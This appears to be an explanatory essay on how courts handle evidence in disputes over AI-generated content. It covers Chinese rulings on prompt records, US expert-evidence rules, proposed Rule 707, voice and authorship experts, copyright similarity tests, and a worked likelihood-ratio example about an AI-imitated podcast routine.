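### Proof of the creative process in China

Chinese courts have been more willing to protect AI output, and they have asked for evidence of how the user made it. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man surnamed Li, who had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion. A blogger had published the picture without his permission. Li could show his prompts and settings, and how changing them had changed the picture. The judges found that these choices reflected his own intellectual effort and awarded him 500 yuan, or about $70.

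Later claimants did less well because they lacked records. A court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, refused to protect a claimant's Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because she could not reproduce the pictures or supply original records of how she had adjusted them. In a case that the Beijing Internet Court publicized in 2025, the claimant offered a re-creation made after the dispute began. The court did not accept it in place of records made during the original creation, and the claim failed.

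These cases involved pictures, but a script would raise the same difficulty. A language model usually gives a different answer each time it receives the same prompt, and the company may have withdrawn the version the writer used. A host who tries to re-create a session two years later may get a different routine, which proves very little about how the first one was written.

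## How do courts admit and weigh expert evidence on style?

Before an American jury hears an expert on writing style or voices, a judge must decide whether the expert's method is reliable enough. Federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case.

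The "more likely than not" standard has been in the rule's text only since 2023. Before that, many courts let experts testify without settling these points and left the jury to decide how much weight to give the testimony, according to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) by Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the federal committee on evidence rules. If an authorship program has been tested only on emails, a judge may now have good reason to keep it out of a podcast case altogether.

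### The Daubert factors

In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to consider when they assess a scientific method: whether it can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether any standards control its use, and how widely specialists accept it. A method need not satisfy every factor. In Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999), the Court extended this assessment to experts of every kind, including those who rely mainly on experience. Mikros concludes that forensic linguists need validated methods and clearly stated error rates for courts to keep admitting their evidence.

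Stylometry does well on testing and publication, but it has no single error rate. LambdaG, the grammar-based program, did much better on chat logs than on news articles, and a judge can't infer from either result how often it would be wrong about an AI imitation of a podcast host. Standards are also weak, because two competent analysts can choose different features and comparison populations.

Speaker comparison has lower error rates, but a judge in a dispute like David Greene's with Google would want to know how often the software confuses people who sound alike. The opinion attached to Greene's complaint also bases a conclusion about training on a comparison of voices. That looks like an unreliable application of a method under Rule 702, even if the scores are accurate.

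But Greene's case is in a California state court, where the Federal Rules do not apply. California judges also exclude speculative expert opinions, and they let a jury hear the results of a new scientific technique only if specialists generally accept the technique.

### Experts on authorship

The best-known American ruling on style evidence is United States v. Van Wyk (2000). Prosecutors in New Jersey accused Roy Van Wyk of writing anonymous threatening letters. Their expert witness was James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had compared the letters with Van Wyk's known writing. The judge allowed Fitzgerald to point out similarities but not to say who had written the letters, because Fitzgerald's method had no known error rate, no recognized standards and little peer review.

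This compromise lets jurors judge each similarity for themselves. But a list of similarities may persuade them just as much as a named author would, and it leaves out how common each feature is. The ruling also fits newer methods poorly. An expert who reports a likelihood ratio does not name an author, but goes well beyond listing similarities. A judge who followed Van Wyk closely might exclude the ratio, while one who thought calibration resolved the objection about error rates might admit it.

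An earlier ruling came closer to the problem of a speaker reading someone else's script. Patricia Hearst, a newspaper heiress, recorded political statements after a radical group kidnapped her in 1974, and later stood trial for joining the group in a bank robbery. Her lawyers called a psychologist, Margaret Singer, to testify that Hearst had spoken the words but not composed them. The trial judge excluded the testimony, partly because the field had not gained general acceptance, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in 1977. Singer's question was sensible, and an expert today could at least cite published tests of a method for answering it.

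Style evidence has been more useful at earlier stages of a case. In 1996 the FBI relied partly on a comparison of writings to get a warrant to search Ted Kaczynski's cabin. Kaczynski had mailed bombs for years and had published a long manifesto. Mikros describes how twelve expressions, including "at any rate", "clearly" and "presumably", linked the manifesto to his other writings. None is unusual alone, but the argument was that few people would use all twelve. A warrant requires only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. Kaczynski pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the comparison.

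Documentary evidence often matters more than style. Paul Ceglia sued for a large share of Facebook, relying on a contract and on emails that he said Mark Zuckerberg had sent him. Facebook's lawyers submitted a report by the linguist Gerald McMenamin, who thought that Zuckerberg had probably not written the emails. The court dismissed the case in 2014 after finding that Ceglia had forged the contract. The most damaging evidence was a different version of the contract that investigators found attached to one of Ceglia's old emails.

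### Experts and mothers on the same voice

Judges have been wary of voice experts too. In United States v. Angleton (2003), a Texas man accused of arranging his wife's murder offered an expert to testify that the voice on an incriminating tape was not his. The expert had compared the recordings by ear and by spectrogram, and the judge excluded the testimony under Daubert. That ruling does not settle how a judge should treat modern software, which produces scores that others can reproduce and test. A federal court in Brooklyn held a hearing on such software about a decade later, but the defendants pleaded guilty before the judge ruled.

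Lay witnesses face a much lower barrier than experts. When George Zimmerman was tried in Florida in 2013 for shooting Trayvon Martin, a teenager, the evidence included an emergency call with someone screaming in the background. The judge excluded the prosecution's voice experts because their techniques were not generally accepted for screams of that kind. Relatives and friends could still testify, and Martin's mother and Zimmerman's mother each told the jury that the voice was her son's. At least one of them was wrong, despite having known her son's voice all his life.

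In federal court, Rule 901 governs this kind of testimony and requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. Anyone who has heard a voice in circumstances that connect it with the speaker, in person or in a recording, can identify it. The witness need not have known the speaker well or have heard the voice before the dispute began. Jurors can then decide how much weight to give the identification.

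This rule predates voice cloning by decades, and in one recent experiment listeners took a clone for the real person about 80% of the time. How much that finding matters depends on what the witness's evidence is meant to prove. If Greene's former colleagues say they hear him in Google's product, that is direct evidence of recognition, which a publicity claim needs. If a host denies recording an endorsement of a fraudulent investment, a colleague who identifies the voice as the host's adds little, because the colleague would say the same of a good clone.

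### Authentic fakes and disputed recordings

Whether an item is authentic under Rule 901 depends on what the party offering it claims it is. A host suing over an AI imitation will offer the episode as the file that the rival published, so the file can be authentic even though the voice is an imitation. The host can prove this with a saved copy and testimony about where it came from. A party who offered the same file as a recording of the host would need evidence that the host was the speaker.

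Rule 902 lets a qualified person authenticate computer records by certifying that an electronic process produced them accurately, or that a copied file matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. An AI company could therefore authenticate its upload logs without having an engineer testify at trial. The certificate would not prove who was using the account or what they meant to do with the file.

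Furman also describes a draft deepfake rule, 901(c), which the committee is holding in case it is needed. A party who calls a recording fake would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 now imposes. The host who denied the investment episode could not force an inquiry merely by calling it a clone, but studio records showing that nobody recorded that day might be enough.

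The committee has not proposed adopting the draft, because it has found few cases. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen said they had dealt with a deepfake dispute. That is some evidence that deepfakes are still rare in court, although judges may not know about fakes that nobody challenged.

### AI output without an expert

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI. It is less clear what happens without an expert, for example when a podcast network's assistant pastes a script into a detector and wants to tell the jury the score. The assistant can truthfully describe the result on the screen but cannot explain how the detector works or how often it is wrong. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT named the culprit, which no evidence rule squarely prevents (Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*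 (2026)).

The original version of proposed Rule 707 required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet Rule 702's requirements if a witness giving the same opinion would have to. It exempted "basic scientific instruments" (UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*). The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting (Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*).

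Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought a rule was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the proposal but did not send it forward. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence" and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies showing a low error rate.

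Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in conditions similar to the case, whether someone independent of the developer has evaluated it, and whether the other side can reproduce the result. The leading AI-text detectors would do fairly well on the criterion of independent evaluation but worse on that of similar conditions, because the tests described earlier did not use podcast scripts.

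In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The advisory committee planned an October symposium on whether it needed either AI rule, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a paper by LCJ, a coalition of companies and defense lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since described the rulemaking as stuck.

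For now, a lawyer who wants to keep out an unexplained detector score has to argue from the existing rules. The lawyer can argue that the assistant is giving an expert opinion without being an expert, or that the score is more likely to mislead the jury than to help it. Rule 901 also mentions evidence that a process "produces an accurate result", but only as a way of authenticating what the process produced, and a printout can be authentic even if the score on it is worthless. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that the rule's wording confuses authenticity with reliability.

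### What experts may say in a copyright case

Copyright law sets its own limit on expert evidence, which comes from Arnstein v. Porter (1946). Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, accused Cole Porter of stealing several songs. The federal appeals court in New York thought a jury should hear the case, and it divided infringement into two questions. Jurors could hear experts analyze the songs when deciding whether Porter had copied, but they had to rely on how the music sounded to ordinary listeners when deciding whether he had taken too much. The court reasoned that a composer's income depends on the approval of the public, not of musicologists. The jury later found for Porter.

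Under Arnstein, a host's expert can testify that a disputed script contains the host's transcription errors, because such errors are evidence of copying. The expert cannot tell jurors that the script takes too much from the host's monologue. The same jurors usually decide both whether the script was copied and whether it takes too much, and they may find it hard to forget the expert's testimony about similarities when they reach the second question. Courts have relaxed this limit on expert testimony for computer programs, which few jurors can read, but ordinary people can judge a comedy routine.

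The Ninth Circuit instead allows experts to help with its extrinsic test, the objective comparison of protected features, but not with the intrinsic test, the jury's impression of "total concept and feel". An expert could therefore show how the aunt routine follows the label-maker monologue step by step. A stylometric score would be of little use even on the extrinsic test, because it mostly measures function words and other features that copyright does not protect.

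A tattoo case has put the intrinsic test in doubt. In 1989 the photographer Jeffrey Sedlik took a portrait of the jazz musician Miles Davis with a finger to his lips. The tattoo artist Katherine Von Drachenberg, known as Kat Von D, traced the photograph in 2017 to make a stencil, then tattooed the image on a friend's arm with the photograph beside her. Her shop advertised the result as "100% exactly the same as the reference". At trial in 2024, the jury examined the arm in person and found that the tattoo was not substantially similar to the photograph.

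In *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the verdict of no infringement, but two of them said that only precedent had stopped them from finding infringement. Judge Kim Wardlaw wanted to abandon the intrinsic test. She thought it made no sense to ask jurors about a work's "total concept", because copyright does not protect concepts. A work's "feel" may also come from elements that anyone can use. Judge Anthony Johnstone added that the court had never reversed a verdict of no infringement under the intrinsic test, because a feeling gives an appeals court almost nothing to review.

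Johnstone traced the problem to a change in the meaning of "total concept and feel". In a 1970 case about greeting cards, the phrase referred to a particular combination of text, artwork and arrangement. Later decisions moved more and more of that comparison into the extrinsic test, until by 1990 the court itself called the intrinsic test "virtually devoid of analysis".

This criticism is persuasive, but a replacement would have drawbacks too. An ordinary listener's reaction is at least some guide to whether an imitation could take the original's audience. Without it, judges and experts would have more control over the result. One law teacher said of the available tests, "Frankly, it's just all vibes", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace ‘Similarity’ Test*.

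In June the Ninth Circuit's chief judge, Murguia (2026), vacated the January ruling in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* and ordered a rehearing by a larger panel. Sedlik's lawyer urged that panel in late September to end the intrinsic test (Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*), and it had not ruled by early December. One complaint before the panel, according to IPPI's *Oct. 6 Panel on Sedlik* (2026), is that the present framework is lopsided because a copyright owner has to win on both tests, while a defendant can win on either.

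Dropping the intrinsic test would probably help a host complaining about the aunt routine, because an expert could set out the copied structure and jurors could not reject the claim because the imitation sounded different. But a host complaining about the dentist routine would lose the only stage at which a similar manner might have influenced the jury.

### How European experts state a likelihood ratio

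European forensic scientists have gone further than American courts in prescribing how experts should express their conclusions. In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), an association of public laboratories, published a guideline under which experts should compare at least two hypotheses and report a likelihood ratio. They should not state how probable either hypothesis is, because that also depends on evidence they have not examined. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator gives similar guidance.

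An expert following this approach would write, "The stylistic findings are about 10 times more probable if the producer supplied the transcripts than if the producer did not." The similar sentence "It is 10 times more probable that the producer supplied the transcripts" is a claim about how probable the hypothesis is, which the expert is not in a position to judge.

The guideline also provides a verbal scale for ratios. A ratio of 2 to 10 means "weak support", 10 to 100 means moderate support, and 100 to 1,000 means moderately strong support. Support is extremely strong only when the ratio exceeds a million. Without data, experts may base a ratio on their own experience if they explain how they reached it.

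English judges have been less comfortable with that last step. In R v T (2010), an expert had used likelihood ratios to assess a shoe print without telling the jury. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction and said experts should not use such formulas for footwear without a firmer statistical basis. English courts have still accepted cautious opinions on style. At the 2008 trial where David Hodgson was convicted of murder, the linguist Malcolm Coulthard told the jury that text messages sent from a missing teenager's phone were more like Hodgson's than her own.

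### A worked case

Suppose a podcast releases a routine that sounds like the host of a rival show, and the host sues. The hypothesis is that the podcast's producer gave an AI system transcripts of the host's show. The producer says the prompt asked only for something deadpan. Before considering the style or the computer records, a juror puts the odds that the producer supplied transcripts at 1 to 50, or about 2%.

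An expert has generated many scripts with the transcripts and many without them, and reports a likelihood ratio of 10 for the stylistic evidence. The odds become

(1 / 50) × 10 = 0.2,

which is a probability of 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%. The AI company then produces a log. It shows that the producer's account uploaded a file with the name of the host's show the day before the routine appeared, but the file itself is gone. Suppose this evidence has a likelihood ratio of 200. The odds rise to

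0.2 × 200 = 40,

or about 98%. The host has to show only that copying is more likely than not, so 17% would lose and 98% would win. The log alone would have been enough, since it would raise the original odds to 200 / 50 = 4, or 80%.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the style and the log are independent under each hypothesis. This means that if a juror already knew whether the producer had supplied transcripts, learning about the log would not change the probability of a close stylistic match.

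That assumption could easily fail. Suppose a close match occurs in 50% of cases with transcripts and 5% without, and a log entry like this one in 80% of cases with transcripts and 0.4% without. Those figures give the ratios of 10 and 200. But perhaps the entry appears without transcripts only when a producer has uploaded a short written guide to the host's style, and perhaps the guide produces a close match half the time. Then the match and the entry occur together in 0.80 × 0.50 = 40% of cases with transcripts and 0.004 × 0.50 = 0.2% of cases without. The combined likelihood ratio is

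0.40 / 0.002 = 200,

not 2,000. The final odds are 4, or 80%, so the stylistic match has added nothing to the log. The host's lawyers should therefore ask whether the company recorded the file's size. Two hundred transcripts would take up several megabytes, and a style guide only a few kilobytes.

The same mistake can occur within the stylistic evidence. If three programs each give a ratio of 10 for the same script, the combined ratio is not 1,000, because all three may be responding to the same clipped sentences.

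Even if the 98% figure is correct for all three routines, it would be evidence only that the producer used the transcripts. The copyright claim should still fail for the dentist routine, which took no protected expression. It would be arguable for the aunt routine and strong for the roommate routine.

Better proof of copying would not help with the dentist routine. Von Drachenberg did not dispute that she had worked from Sedlik's photograph, and the jury still found for her. The host might have a separate claim over the upload, since putting transcripts into an AI system copies them, but the producer could argue fair use.

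### Should jurors see the numbers?

The main argument for showing jurors a likelihood ratio is that verbal descriptions are vaguer and easier to misread. "Consistent with" can describe a ratio of 2 or 2,000. In a 2013 experiment by the psychologist Kristy Martire and colleagues, some people who heard that evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution became less inclined to believe in guilt, although the evidence pointed toward it. Expressing the strength of the evidence as a number reduced this effect. Numbers also make an expert's assumptions easier to challenge. A lawyer can ask where the 5% came from, or whether the expert allowed for a style guide, but has little to question if the expert says only that the resemblance is striking.

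The best-known warning against using probabilities as evidence is People v. Collins (1968). Witnesses to a robbery in Los Angeles had described a blonde woman with a ponytail and a Black man with a beard and mustache leaving in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor proposed a probability for each feature, multiplied them, and told the jury that the chance of another couple matching was 1 in 12 million. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Nobody had offered evidence for the individual probabilities, and the features were not independent, since many men with beards also have mustaches.

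Laurence Tribe, a law professor at Harvard, objected more broadly in 1971 that jurors may give too much weight to evidence expressed as a number and too little to things like a witness's honesty. In the worked case, a juror who found the producer's testimony convincing might think it improper to disagree with the 98% figure. The starting odds of 1 to 50 are also a personal judgment. If they had been 1 to 500, the same evidence would have produced a probability of 80%, even assuming independence.

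In R v Adams, an English rape case from the 1990s, the prosecution relied on a DNA match, but the victim had failed to pick out the defendant and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. The court let a defense expert show jurors how to put a figure on each piece of evidence and combine the figures. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial and, after a second conviction, said firmly that juries should not use the method for evidence of that kind.

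These objections apply much more strongly to some of the numbers in the worked case than to others. The ratio of 10 came from an experiment that the producer's expert could repeat. It is hard to imagine a comparable experiment for the ratio of 200, which depends on how often people upload a file with a podcast's name for some other reason. A judge could reasonably let the expert report the 10, with its margin of error, and have an engineer explain the log without putting a number on it. The expert should leave the starting odds and the final probability to the jury.
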